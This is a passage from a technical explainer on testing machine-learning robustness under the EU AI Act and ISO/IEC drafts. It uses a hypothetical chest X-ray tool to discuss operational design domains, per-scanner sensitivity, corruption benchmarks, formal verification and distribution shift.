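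Exclusions come next, even though the limits already imply them, because a hospital will notice "not for children" sooner than "patients aged 18 and over". Giving the reason for each exclusion also helps users decide how to respond. Valot and colleagues narrow their domain where they have too little data and where the model behaves poorly. A hospital might offer to help collect images of an untested group, but it should not use the tool on a group for which the tool is known to fail.

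The provider then marks the limits that software can check while the system runs. The helicopter's software applies its rules to each input and labels the weight estimate valid or invalid. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) assigns this job to the pre-processing step or the wider system, which should pass on only inputs that fit the component's defined input space. X-ray files usually record the patient's age, the view and the scanner model, so the X-ray tool can check all three if the records are correct. It cannot tell from a single image whether the mix of scanners still meets the stated conditions.

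Finally, the provider links each limit to the test data behind it. For the X-ray tool, the result might look like this:

| Attribute | Inside the domain | Excluded | Expected mix | Check in use | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 and over | Children | Not stated | Age in the file | 4,000 from adults |
| View | Frontal | Side views | All frontal | View in the file | 4,000 frontal |
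| Scanner | A, B, C | Other models | 50/30/20 | Model in the file | 2,000 / 1,200 / 800 |

The first row is the weakest because it omits the expected mix of ages, so a hospital with many patients over 80 can't tell whether the test included more than a few of them.

### The trouble with scanner C

The link to test data lets the provider break down the 92%:

| Scanner | Collapsed lungs | Flagged | Sensitivity |
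|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| B | 120 | 111 | 92.5% |
| C | 80 | 69 | 86.25% |
| All | 400 | 368 | 92% |

The tool misses about one collapsed lung in seventeen on scanner A and one in seven on scanner C. A hospital that owns only scanner C is within the stated domain but can expect sensitivity below the minimum. Assessment under ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 would reveal this shortfall, because the standard requires each part of the domain to be assessed against its own threshold.

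The draft also describes a similar case, a speech recogniser whose domain has equal numbers of men and women. If 80% of a customer's speakers are male, the draft treats any change in performance as a question of "out-of-distribution" robustness, even though every speaker belongs to the domain. The hospital's images are likewise all inside the limits but statistically unlike the test set.

The result for scanner C is also uncertain. With 80 cases, the tool's true sensitivity on that scanner could plausibly be from about 77% to 92%, and two more correct flags would have raised the measured sensitivity above the floor. The provider therefore can't be sure that the tool falls short on scanner C, but it hasn't shown that the tool is good enough there either.

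One remedy is to exclude scanner C from the conditions of use. The provider can do this immediately, and the tool can enforce it by reading the scanner model from the file. Sensitivity on the other two scanners is 93.4% (299 of 320), so the reported sensitivity rises even though the tool hasn't changed. The hospital that has only scanner C can no longer use the tool.

The provider could instead keep scanner C and declare a separate figure for it in the instructions for use. The hospital could then decide whether a tool that finds about 86% of collapsed lungs is better than none, which it may well be at night when no radiologist is free. But to estimate that figure to within three percentage points, the provider would need images of about 500 collapsed lungs from scanner C instead of 80. Scanner C's result would also still be below the floor. The draft standard lets the provider set different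 thresholds for different parts of a domain, but only before the test, so it is too late to lower the floor for scanner C.

Improving the model is the only remedy that helps the patients, and it is the slowest. Training on more images from scanner C may not work. In a pilot study with classical machine-learning methods, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that adding data may not undo the effects of an unbalanced training set. The provider would also need fresh test images and would have to retest on scanners A and B in case the new model does worse there.

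It seems safest to exclude scanner C first and readmit it after an improvement. A separate figure for that scanner is a reasonable alternative if the provider has enough images to support it and set a lower floor for the scanner in advance, for a clinical reason.

### Data for the setting of use

Article 10 of the AI Act, on data governance, gives these choices legal weight. James Davenport, who leads the working group on the European data standard, sets out its wording in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). Providers must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, representative enough for the intended purpose, and as complete and error-free as possible. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also take into account the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system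 to be used. The European Commission's *Article 10* page summarises the first duty as using data that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors", which sounds much stricter than the law.

A stated domain makes these duties easier to check because its attributes describe the setting and an assessor can compare the data with its expected mix. Article 10 also requires the provider to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. Having only 80 collapsed lungs from scanner C might well be such a gap.

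The wording of Article 10 doesn't settle whether the data should represent the provider's whole market or each hospital. The 50/30/20 mix describes all the provider's expected customers together, and perhaps no single hospital has it. The test set represents that market well but the hospital with only scanner C badly. Since the law refers to the specific setting of use, and patients are treated in one hospital at a time, the provider should at least report results for each kind of setting it knows it will sell to.

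Under the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 122*), a provider that trained and tested its system on data reflecting the intended setting should be presumed to comply with the corresponding data-governance measure. The presumption does not cover robustness, which the provider must still show.

Test data must also be independent of the training data. The June 2025 outline of the European data standard, which Davenport presents, includes the "semantic independence of testing data", and DIS 24029-3 includes the same condition. If a patient has two X-rays taken on consecutive days, and one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the files differ but the test partly measures memorization.

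### Covering the combinations

The provider found scanner C's weakness by checking one attribute at a time, but some weaknesses appear only when several conditions coincide, such as an elderly patient, a low exposure and a particular scanner. If the provider describes its images by ten attributes with four categories each, there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, combinations. Its 4,000 test images could cover at most 0.4% of them.

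Software testers have long dealt with this by covering small groups of factors instead of all of them at once. In *pairwise* testing, every pair of values occurs in at least one test. For *n* attributes with *v* values each, the number of combinations of *t* values is

*v*^*t* × C(*n*, *t*)

where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* attributes from *n*. The ten attributes of the X-ray images give 16 × 45 = 720 pairs, and each image covers 45 of them. The savings can be enormous. Kuhn, in *Combinatorial Testing*, gives the example of a system with 34 on-off switches, which has 17 billion possible settings. Only 33 tests cover every combination of three switches, and 85 cover every combination of four.

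According to NIST, the US standards institute, one or two factors cause most software failures, and it has seen none that needed more than six. It therefore considers testing all pairs of factors insufficient, but regards testing all four-way to six-way combinations as very strong assurance. This evidence concerns software bugs, which a single test can reveal under the right conditions. But a neural network that misses one in seven collapsed lungs on a particular scanner will probably pass a single test on that scanner.

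Pairwise coverage can still reveal gaps in a data set. Lanus and Freeman measure it on a toy set of four animals (orca, wolf, otter and owl). Three attributes record whether each animal has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or in woods. The set covers 10 of the 12 possible pairs of attribute values. It has no hairy animal that lays eggs and no egg-layer that lives in the ocean, so a platypus or a penguin would be new to a model trained on it.

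The result also depends on how the testers divide up the attributes. *M³-Test* (2026) shows this with systems that answer questions about images. If testers treat the altered images as values of one factor and the altered questions as values of another, pairwise coverage requires testing every altered image with every altered question. If they instead treat the kind of alteration and its strength as separate factors, they need fewer tests but cover fewer of the full combinations. A claim to have covered "all pairs" therefore means little without the list of factors.

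Where a missed combination could be fatal, engineers may want to cover everything that matters. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain, but leaves open how to demonstrate this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, and apply it to a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. The engineers merge related attributes where they can and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. When two aircraft are seconds apart, for instance, only small differences in altitude are dangerous. They then cut each remaining range into bins, which should be finer where the risk is higher, and calculate

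coverage = combinations with at least one test ÷ combinations that remain

The target is a coverage of 1, and any combinations still missing are the ones to test next. In the case study, the method cut the space to be checked by about 60%. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary for correct behaviour but not a guarantee of it. By their formula, one X-ray from scanner C would be enough to cover that scanner.

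Coverage also conflicts with matching the mix of cases expected in use. A test set spread evenly over all combinations contains far too many rare cases, so its average doesn't predict performance in use. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) demonstrated this in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* with a program that classifies pedestrians. Its developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. An even spread of test images gave a significantly different figure, while test sets that followed the real mix of each attribute came much closer to the developer's. Test sets that also reflected links between attributes, such as age and height, came closer still.

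Random sampling requires many tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes at least 9,326 tests for a single region of the domain. Collecting that many images for each of 720 pairs is impractical. A provider probably needs two test sets, a random sample in the expected mix of conditions for the figures it declares and a smaller set that covers combinations of conditions to look for weak spots. It should not average the results from the two sets.

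### Domains that mislead

A stated domain can follow the whole procedure and still be misleading. Some limits, such as "images of diagnostic quality", sound exact but can't be checked, since two radiologists may disagree about the same image. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machinery, warns against such "fuzzy" boundaries because engineers can measure test coverage reliably only if the boundaries are clear. The provider of the X-ray tool could replace the phrase with a minimum resolution and a range of exposures. Other limits, such as "no previous lung surgery", are clear, but the software can't detect them. A person would have to check these in the patient's notes, and the instructions should name that person.

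Attributes missing from the provider's list are harder to spot. Suppose hospitals use scanner C mostly at the bedside, for patients too ill to stand. When a patient is lying down, the escaped air tends to collect at the front of the chest, where it is harder to see on a frontal image. The low sensitivity might then come from the posture rather than the scanner. Excluding scanner C would deny the tool to a hospital that uses it for standing patients, and would not protect patients imaged lying down with scanner A. To tell the two explanations apart, the provider needs images of both postures from the same scanner. If posture was never on its list, the provider would not notice that these images were missing, and its coverage figure could still be 100%.

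The third fault is drawing the domain too narrowly, which makes the results look better. Suppose the provider excludes scanner C, all bedside images and everyone over 80, then advertises a sensitivity of 96%. An emergency department sees 100 collapsed lungs, but only 50 are inside the new domain. The tool flags 48 of those and does not assess the other 50, so it finds fewer than half of the department's cases. A radiologist will still read the excluded images, but without the early warning the department bought the tool to get.

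A provider can have good reasons to narrow the domain, as the helicopter engineers did. But removing the groups with the worst results always raises the average, even if some of those groups did badly only by chance. The provider should therefore test the narrower domain on new data. It should also publish the share of expected cases that fall inside the domain next to the accuracy figure, so that readers are much less likely to mistake 96% accuracy on half the cases for a good result.

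Article 10 offers limited protection here, because it ties the data to an intended purpose that the provider writes. Article 9 is more useful, because it requires the provider to consider foreseeable misuse. Many hospitals send chest images to such tools automatically, so the tools will receive bedside images even if the instructions exclude them. Under the Act, the intended purpose also depends partly on sales material. A provider whose brochure promises faster diagnosis for "every emergency department" will struggle to argue that the intended purpose never included patients who cannot stand.

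## Testing with perturbed and corrupted inputs

Inputs inside a stated domain can still arrive damaged. Patients move during X-rays, scanners add noise, and people typing quickly swap letters. A provider can measure how much such damage affects the system by damaging good test inputs in a controlled way and running the system on them again.

Corruption tests imitate accidents rather than attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes robustness to corruption as average accuracy over the kinds of damage that occur in practice. Robustness to attack is accuracy under the worst small change that could be designed against a particular classifier, so good results on noisy images are weak evidence that a classifier can resist attack.

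In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) also warn that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type. For example, a tool that copes with noisy images may fail on blurred ones.

### Two kinds of test

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, the draft international standard on statistical methods, has two main kinds of test. In one, the provider measures performance under normal conditions, then measures it in the same way under changed conditions:

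performance drop = result under normal conditions − result under changed conditions

In what ISO/IEC calls a targeted assessment, engineers write down one behaviour they expect, such as "the flag stays the same after we add this much noise". They then test the system on many inputs and count how often it fails to behave that way.

When testers cannot simulate a change in conditions, they can still measure the performance drop by collecting images taken under the new conditions, but they need the correct answer for every image. A targeted test often needs no correct answers, because it compares the system's output on an image with its output on an altered copy. A hospital could run one on last night's X-rays before a radiologist had read them. But the testers must understand how images get damaged well enough to reproduce the damage.

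The two tests can give quite different results for the same system. Suppose the provider of the X-ray tool adds noise to its 400 images of collapsed lungs, and the tool now misses 20 that it had flagged and flags 8 that it had missed. The number flagged falls from 368 to 356, so sensitivity falls three percentage points, from 92% to 89%. But the tool changed its answer on 28 images, so a targeted test that requires unchanged answers has a failure rate of 7%. The drop in sensitivity is smaller because the 8 gains offset 8 of the losses, although they don't help the patients whose collapsed lungs the tool now misses.

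The provider also needs a limit on false alarms. If noise made the tool flag every image, its sensitivity would rise to 100% and the performance drop would be negative.

How a network should respond to a changed input depends on the change. In the draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC defines *stability* as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and *sensitivity* as the extent to which the output varies. (Sensitivity here does not mean the share of collapsed lungs that the X-ray tool finds.) A network should ignore a change that is only noise and respond to one that carries information. If someone mirrors a chest X-ray, the answer to "is a lung collapsed?" should stay the same, but the answer to "which lung?" should switch. A tester who expected stability on both questions would mark correct answers to the second as failures.

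When the output is a number, some variation is usually acceptable. The Spanish supervisory agency AESIA (2025) gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, which has to keep the dose within the manufacturer's recommended limits when its inputs vary.

### Limits set before the test

For both kinds of test, the provider must set a threshold in advance, either the largest acceptable drop in performance or the largest acceptable failure rate. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the threshold should reflect the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice, and the provider must justify it in the documentation. The system passes if the measured value is below the threshold. The draft gives no figures, which is reasonable because a three-point drop has different consequences when detecting collapsed lungs than when reading postcodes.

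"In advance" allows some flexibility. The provider should set thresholds at the start of a project, but if it hasn't, it may set them during development in light of a baseline measurement. Waiting can be sensible, because nobody can name a realistic limit for an untried method, but by then the provider knows roughly how the model behaves, so the written justification matters more. An assessor can examine a reason such as "four points, because a radiologist reads every image within two hours anyway", but the model's ability to meet a four-point limit isn't much of a reason for choosing it.

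A test that limits the drop in performance should also set a minimum level of performance. Without one, a tool that finds 70% of collapsed lungs with or without noise would pass, because its drop is zero. The X-ray provider avoids this problem because it measures its four-point limit from 92%, so sensitivity may not fall below 88%.

The draft requires the provider to test each perturbation separately where possible, and then in "meaningful combinations". An X-ray of a restless patient at low exposure, for example, is both blurred and noisy. Blur and noise might each lower the score by two points alone but by ten together, because the noise hides an edge that the blur had already made faint. The draft doesn't define "meaningful", and fifteen types of perturbation at five strengths already give 2,625 pairs. It seems best to start with pairs that have a common cause, such as the low exposure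 and tilted posture of a patient X-rayed in bed.

Moving the software to other hardware can also change its results. A network on a tablet may round its calculations more coarsely than the same network on the provider's server. ISO/IEC recommends checking that the system still meets its thresholds after such a move.

### A pass with too little data

The noise test looks like a clear pass, since the drop is three points and the limit is four. But the 400 images are a sample, and another 400 would give a somewhat different drop. Because the provider ran the tool on the same images with and without noise, it can work out the uncertainty from the answers that changed. If the tool loses *b* cases and gains *c* out of *n*, an approximate upper bound on the true drop is

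(*b* − *c*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The first term is the measured drop and the second is a margin for chance. The factor 1.645 makes their sum a one-sided 95% upper bound, so the bound falls below the true drop in only about 5% of tests. With *b* = 20, *c* = 8 and *n* = 400, the measured drop is 3.0 points and the margin is 2.2, so the bound is about 5.2 points. The measured drop is within the limit, but the data do not rule out a true drop above it.

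Under the draft's rule, the tool is robust to this noise, because the rule uses only the measured drop. If the true drop were five points, a test of this size would still measure a drop below four points about one time in five. A provider could adopt a stricter rule that requires the upper bound to be below the limit. ISO/IEC already mentions statistical hypothesis tests for another method, which estimates the probability of rare failures, so a similar rule for performance drops would fit easily into the draft.

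The stricter rule is harder to meet, though. With 400 images and about as many changed answers as before, the tool could pass with a net loss of at most seven cases, which is less than two points. If the true drop is three points, the provider would need images of about 1,900 collapsed lungs to expect a bound below four. Adding fresh noise to the same 400 images would not help enough, because it adds no new patients. Testing the same images with and without noise has already lowered the bound, which would have been about 6.4 points with a separate set of 400 noisy images and the same two sensitivities.

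A provider that can't collect that many images should at least publish the bound next to the measured drop. An assessor could then decide whether a possible drop of five points is tolerable in a hospital where a radiologist reads every image anyway.

The average also doesn't show where the losses are. If the whole net loss of twelve cases came from scanner C, which supplied 80 of the 400 images, sensitivity on that scanner would fall from 86% to 71%.

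### What formal verification can prove

Sampling leaves some doubt however many images the provider tests. Formal verification, the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, uses mathematical proof instead of sampling, but the statement to be proved is much narrower. Engineers describe the network as a mathematical function, state a property it should have, and run a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

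For the X-ray tool, the property might be that no change of up to 1% in pixel brightness removes the flag from one particular image. A proof would cover every such altered version of that image, far more than anyone could test, but it would not cover the next patient's image. ISO/IEC calls such a property local, while a global property holds for all inputs. Engineers can state global properties where each input has a clear meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions, but hardly for the pixels of an X-ray. A network can also be provably stable but incorrect, if it misses a collapsed lung on every altered version of an image.

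Verification is also limited by network size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a competition for verification programs in which the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, had only 18 problems, with a total time limit of six hours. The benchmark for vision transformers, a design behind many current image models, used networks of about 70,000 parameters. Many commercial models have billions. The competition figures are the sizes that researchers attempted, and a program can run out of time on a network of any size.

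The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its number of inputs as well as its number of parameters. One benchmark had networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, while VGG-16 has about 150,000 inputs. Rounding also makes verification harder, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Ladner and colleagues point out that a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

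The tools are improving. A team of two used an AI coding tool to write the second-place program in two months. For now, a provider might prove properties of a small component with a few meaningful inputs, but would have to rely on tests for most large image and language systems.

### Corruption benchmarks

Providers that rely on tests can borrow from benchmarks built to compare image classifiers. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by corrupting the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of the test.

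Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. If *E*₁ to *E*₅ are the classifier's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and *A*₁ to *A*₅ are AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅)

The *mean corruption error* is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100%.

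A lower corruption error doesn't always mean that a classifier is more robust. Suppose a new classifier gets 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of images wrong as fog thickens, and the reference network gets 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% wrong. The new classifier's corruption error is 200/300, or 67%. But if it gets 10% of clean images wrong and the reference gets 30% wrong, fog adds the same amount of error to both at each level, from 10 to 50 percentage points, and the new classifier does better in fog only because it is more accurate on clean images.

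Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which first subtracts the error on clean images. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, but by the relative measure it seemed slightly less robust than AlexNet.

Mean corruption error is useful for ranking models but poorly suited to a conformity claim. It depends on an old reference network and gives snow the same weight as compression, even though snow is irrelevant to a tool that reads chest X-rays. It is more useful for a provider to copy the method, using a fixed list of corruptions, several severity levels, and code that others can run.

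### Results for current models

Modern models do well on ImageNet-C. A general-purpose image model presented in *DINOv3* (2025) was the most robust to its corruptions among the models compared. It is less clear what such results mean. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that blurred, noisy and compressed pictures are common on the web, so models trained on web images have already seen this kind of damage.

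The replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortions that are rare even online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Scores for 58 models spread out again. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most distortions, but people still did better on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. This is good evidence that recent models can handle some distortions they haven't seen before.

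Models that answer questions about images have different weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven such models, all with freely downloadable weights, in 133 corrupted settings. The questions came from MMBench, which depends heavily on the image, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder, professional-level questions that models can partly answer from the text alone. The table gives the average drop in accuracy for the nine models in the main comparison.

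| Change to the image | Drop on MMBench (points) | Drop on MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Upside down | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Mild frosted-glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Mirrored | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Severely reducing brightness lowered MMBench scores by only 1.6 points, much less than the mild blur did, though the blur is far less noticeable. The mild version of this blur even did more harm than the strong one. Enlarging or warping the image caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because the models process an image in small patches, and such changes disturb the detail within each patch. Reducing brightness leaves that detail mostly intact.

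Most mild corruptions lowered scores by a point or less, so an average over all of them would hide the few that did more damage. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Rankings also changed with the task, and the model with the lowest mean corruption error on MMMU-Pro ranked seventh of nine on MMBench. These models had 4 to 30 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may well behave differently.

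A small drop can also mean that a model barely uses the image. Saxena and colleagues checked this by removing the images altogether. One small model lost only seven points on MMMU-Pro without them, and corrupting the images slightly improved its score on average. They therefore also express each drop as a share of what the image contributes:

relative corruption error = performance drop / (accuracy with clean image − accuracy without image)

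If adding an image raises a model's accuracy by ten percentage points and blurring the image lowers it by five, the blur has removed half of the image's benefit. This comparison would be a sensible check for a hospital tool that reads both the X-ray and the doctor's referral note. If the tool can guess the answer from the note, its accuracy on noisy images doesn't show how well it reads them.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, a study of 13 models, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy can even rise when images are mildly corrupted. They recommend separating the questions that a model originally got right from those it got wrong, as with the 20 losses and 8 gains of the X-ray tool. They also look at the model's probability for each answer. Suppose noise lowers the X-ray tool's score for a collapsed lung from 0.95 to 0.55, and the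 tool flags anything above 0.5. The tool still flags the image, but a little more noise would remove the flag. Sui, Li and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose answers tend to change, so their study is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

### Typing errors and changed words

For text, ISO/IEC takes its examples from CheckList, a method Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. Testers apply the same automatic change to many sentences and check one expected behaviour. For example, the output should stay the same when they swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors or add a random web address to the end of a social media post. Other changes should have an effect in a known direction. If testers add a positive phrase to a review, a sentiment classifier should not become much less confident that the review is positive.

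Such tests would suit the program that ranks CVs, and the provider could run them without asking a recruiter for the correct rank. A typing error in a street name should not change an applicant's rank, and adding a relevant qualification should not lower it.

AESIA describes a similar test for a system that predicts whether a police report is false. The worst error is to classify a true complaint as false, because the police may then not deal with it properly. The test is meant to show whether a few keywords can change the result. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces a random 5% of the words in each with words from a broad Spanish list, and studies how the system's output changes.

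The test is easy to run and addresses a real danger, but random replacement produces sentences that nobody would write and can alter the facts. If "stole" becomes "sold", the system may be right to change its answer. The example also sets no limit on how many answers may change. A provider could improve the test by having people read a sample of the altered reports, adding more natural changes such as typing errors and regional expressions, and separately counting the true complaints for which the answer changes to "false".

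AESIA also suggests comparing the system's predictions with those of a function built from word counts, and calls this a formal method. The comparison does not prove robustness in the sense of ISO/IEC 24029-2, because two programs that rely on the same keywords will agree even when both are wrong.

Missing data is a likely problem in records with fixed fields. In another of the agency's examples, a system that evaluates employees for promotion may unfairly rate those it has less information about. A provider could test for this by deleting fields from complete records and checking how far each person moves in the ranking.

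### Choosing realistic damage

The provider decides which types of damage to test, so it could choose those its system handles well. To prevent this, the ISO/IEC draft recommends a formal description of each type, with its variability, its intensity and a justification. The draft's examples arise from data collection, such as power-line interference in heart recordings, and accents and background noise in speech. For the X-ray tool, the list might include noise from low exposure, blur from movement, tilted posture, and the compression and resizing that hospital software applies when it stores images. Resizing was among the most damaging changes for the models that Saxena and colleagues tested, but it is easy to overlook because it seems harmless.

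Measurements are a better basis than appearance for setting the strength of the damage. The provider could measure the noise in a thousand recent images from its customers, then set the mild level at the middle of that range and the severe level at the noisiest 1%. It should also test the levels in between, because the results for frosted-glass blur show that a system can pass at a strong level and fail at a weaker one.

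Some damage destroys the information that the task needs. Before the test, a few radiologists should look at the noisiest images without knowing the answers. If they can't find the collapsed lungs, the provider can't reasonably expect the tool to, and should set the domain's noise limit below that level.

The provider should report results for each type and strength of corruption separately. Averaging them involves an assumption about how often each occurs, and the provider can improve the average by adding a few harmless corruptions to the list.

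### Training on the tested corruptions

A system performs much better on types of corruption it has been trained on. Li and colleagues took a model that had not been trained on their six distortions and trained it further on more than 336,000 images with those distortions. Its average accuracy on distorted images rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on images covered with stickers rose from 25% to 67%. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. They did this only to check that the task was solvable, and they suspect that the model learned to exploit quirks of the distortions that people would not use.

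Gains from training on one type of corruption may not carry over to others. In earlier work cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich, training on one type of blur was not enough to make a network robust to other types. They therefore discourage researchers from training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and ask those who do to say so clearly.

A provider, unlike a researcher, wants its product to work, so if bedside machines produce a certain kind of noise, it should train on that noise. A good result then fairly measures how the tool handles that noise, but it is misleading to present it as evidence of robustness to image damage in general. To support the broader claim, the provider can keep some corruptions out of training. For example, it might train on noise and motion blur and reserve compression and focus errors for the test.

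This is harder for a provider that starts from someone else's model, because it may not know which images the model was originally trained on. Simulated noise is also a weaker test if the same program adds it to the training and test images, because the tool may learn that program's noise patterns rather than those of a real scanner. The provider can check for this by comparing the tool's sensitivity on images with real noise to its sensitivity on clean images to which the program has added the same amount of noise.

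## Testing on data from other places and times

To claim that its chest X-ray tool works at other hospitals, a provider needs data from other hospitals. If it adds noise to its own X-rays, the images still show the same patients and have the same radiologists' labels. Another hospital has different patients, machines and radiologists, and altering images cannot reproduce all of those differences.

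### Three kinds of shift

In the post office example, a shift could change P(*x*), P(*y* | *x*) or both. Statisticians can also split the same distribution the other way round, starting from the correct answers:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*)

Three kinds of shift have names, and each could occur when a new hospital buys the X-ray tool:

- **Covariate shift** changes P(*x*) but not P(*y* | *x*). The hospital has more patients over 80, so its images look different, but any given image is as likely as before to show a collapsed lung.
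- **Label shift** changes P(*y*) but not P(*x* | *y*). The buyer is a check-up clinic where only 2% of images show a collapsed lung, instead of 10%, but collapsed lungs look the same there as anywhere else.
- **Concept shift** changes P(*y* | *x*). The hospital counts a collapsed lung only if it needs treatment, so an image with a thin rim of escaped air now has a different correct answer.

The cases overlap. A faint line near the edge of the lung is more likely to be harmless at the check-up clinic, so P(*y* | *x*) has changed there too. It still counts as label shift because collapsed lungs look the same.

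Each kind of shift affects different results. At the clinic, the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay at 92% and 90%, but its flags become much less reliable. In the provider's test, 368 of the 728 flagged images, about half, showed a collapsed lung. Among 10,000 images at the clinic, the tool would correctly flag 184 and wrongly flag 980, so only about one flag in six would be right.

A provider could therefore test at ten clinics with different rates of collapsed lungs, measure the same sensitivity at each, and learn nothing about how well the system works for patients over 80. Concept shift, as with the accountants' CVs, may not show in the inputs at all, so the provider can detect it only by using diagnoses made under the new hospital's definition.

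### A bound on the error elsewhere

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much worse a classifier can do in a new place. For a classifier *h* that engineers choose from a class of possible classifiers *H*,

ε_new(*h*) ≤ ε_home(*h*) + ½ *d* + λ

Here ε_home is the error rate on the kind of data the provider already has, and ε_new is the error rate in the new place.

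The divergence, *d*, measures how much the inputs at the two hospitals differ in ways that classifiers in *H* can detect. Any two classifiers in *H* disagree at some rate on inputs from the home hospital and at some rate on inputs from the new one. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs, is ½ *d*. Engineers can estimate *d* without any diagnoses by training a classifier to distinguish the two hospitals' images. The more accurate that classifier is, the larger the estimated divergence.

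The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two places that any single classifier in *H* could achieve. Concept shift makes λ large. If two hospitals received identical images but gave 6% of them opposite diagnoses, every classifier would be wrong about each of those images at one hospital or the other, so λ would be at least 6%. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) labels the two penalties in a related bound "covariate shift" and "posterior drift", another name for concept shift.

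The X-ray tool made 392 mistakes on 4,000 images, an error rate of 9.8%. If ½ *d* were 12% and λ were 5%, its error rate at the new hospital would be at most 26.8%. It could be far lower, because the bound covers the worst case.

In practice, the bound is rarely this informative. Estimating the divergence from *m* images per hospital adds a margin for chance:

4 × √((2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*)

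where *v*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of classifiers is, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. With *v* = 1,000, *m* = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is about 5.6, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Large neural networks are usually far more flexible than that. Nor can a provider calculate λ without diagnoses from the new hospital, and if it has enough of those, it can simply measure the error.

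The bound is more useful for showing what a claim has to specify. Both *d* and λ refer to a particular new place, so they can't be calculated for a claim that a tool works "at any hospital". However many hospitals the provider has tested, the next one may use a definition of a collapsed lung under which the tool fails. *Lost in Vagueness* similarly calls instructions such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" too vague, since a model may cope with different distributions within one field and fail completely on inputs from another. The provider has to name the kinds of hospital, the period and the definition of a collapsed lung that its claim covers.

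### Rebuilt test sets and natural shifts

Even a small, unintended shift can lower a model's accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid annotators the same instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

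Recht and colleagues concluded that the models were less accurate on the new images because those images were probably slightly harder. If researchers had caused the drop by tuning their models to the original test images for years, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they tended to lose less, and the ranking of models barely changed.

They had tried to prevent this by measuring, for each image, the share of annotators who agreed that it showed the labelled object, then choosing new images with the same shares as the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that this matching was flawed. With only about ten annotators per image, the shares were noisy, and the raw pool of web photographs probably contained many unclear pictures. A new image that scored 75% was therefore often an unclear one whose score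 was too high by chance.

When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each image, the average share who said the label fit was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. A provider could introduce the same bias if it matched cases from two hospitals by one radiologist's rating of their difficulty. The correction explains most of the drop but doesn't remove it. The models still got more of the new images wrong, and a model would also make more errors at a hospital with harder cases.

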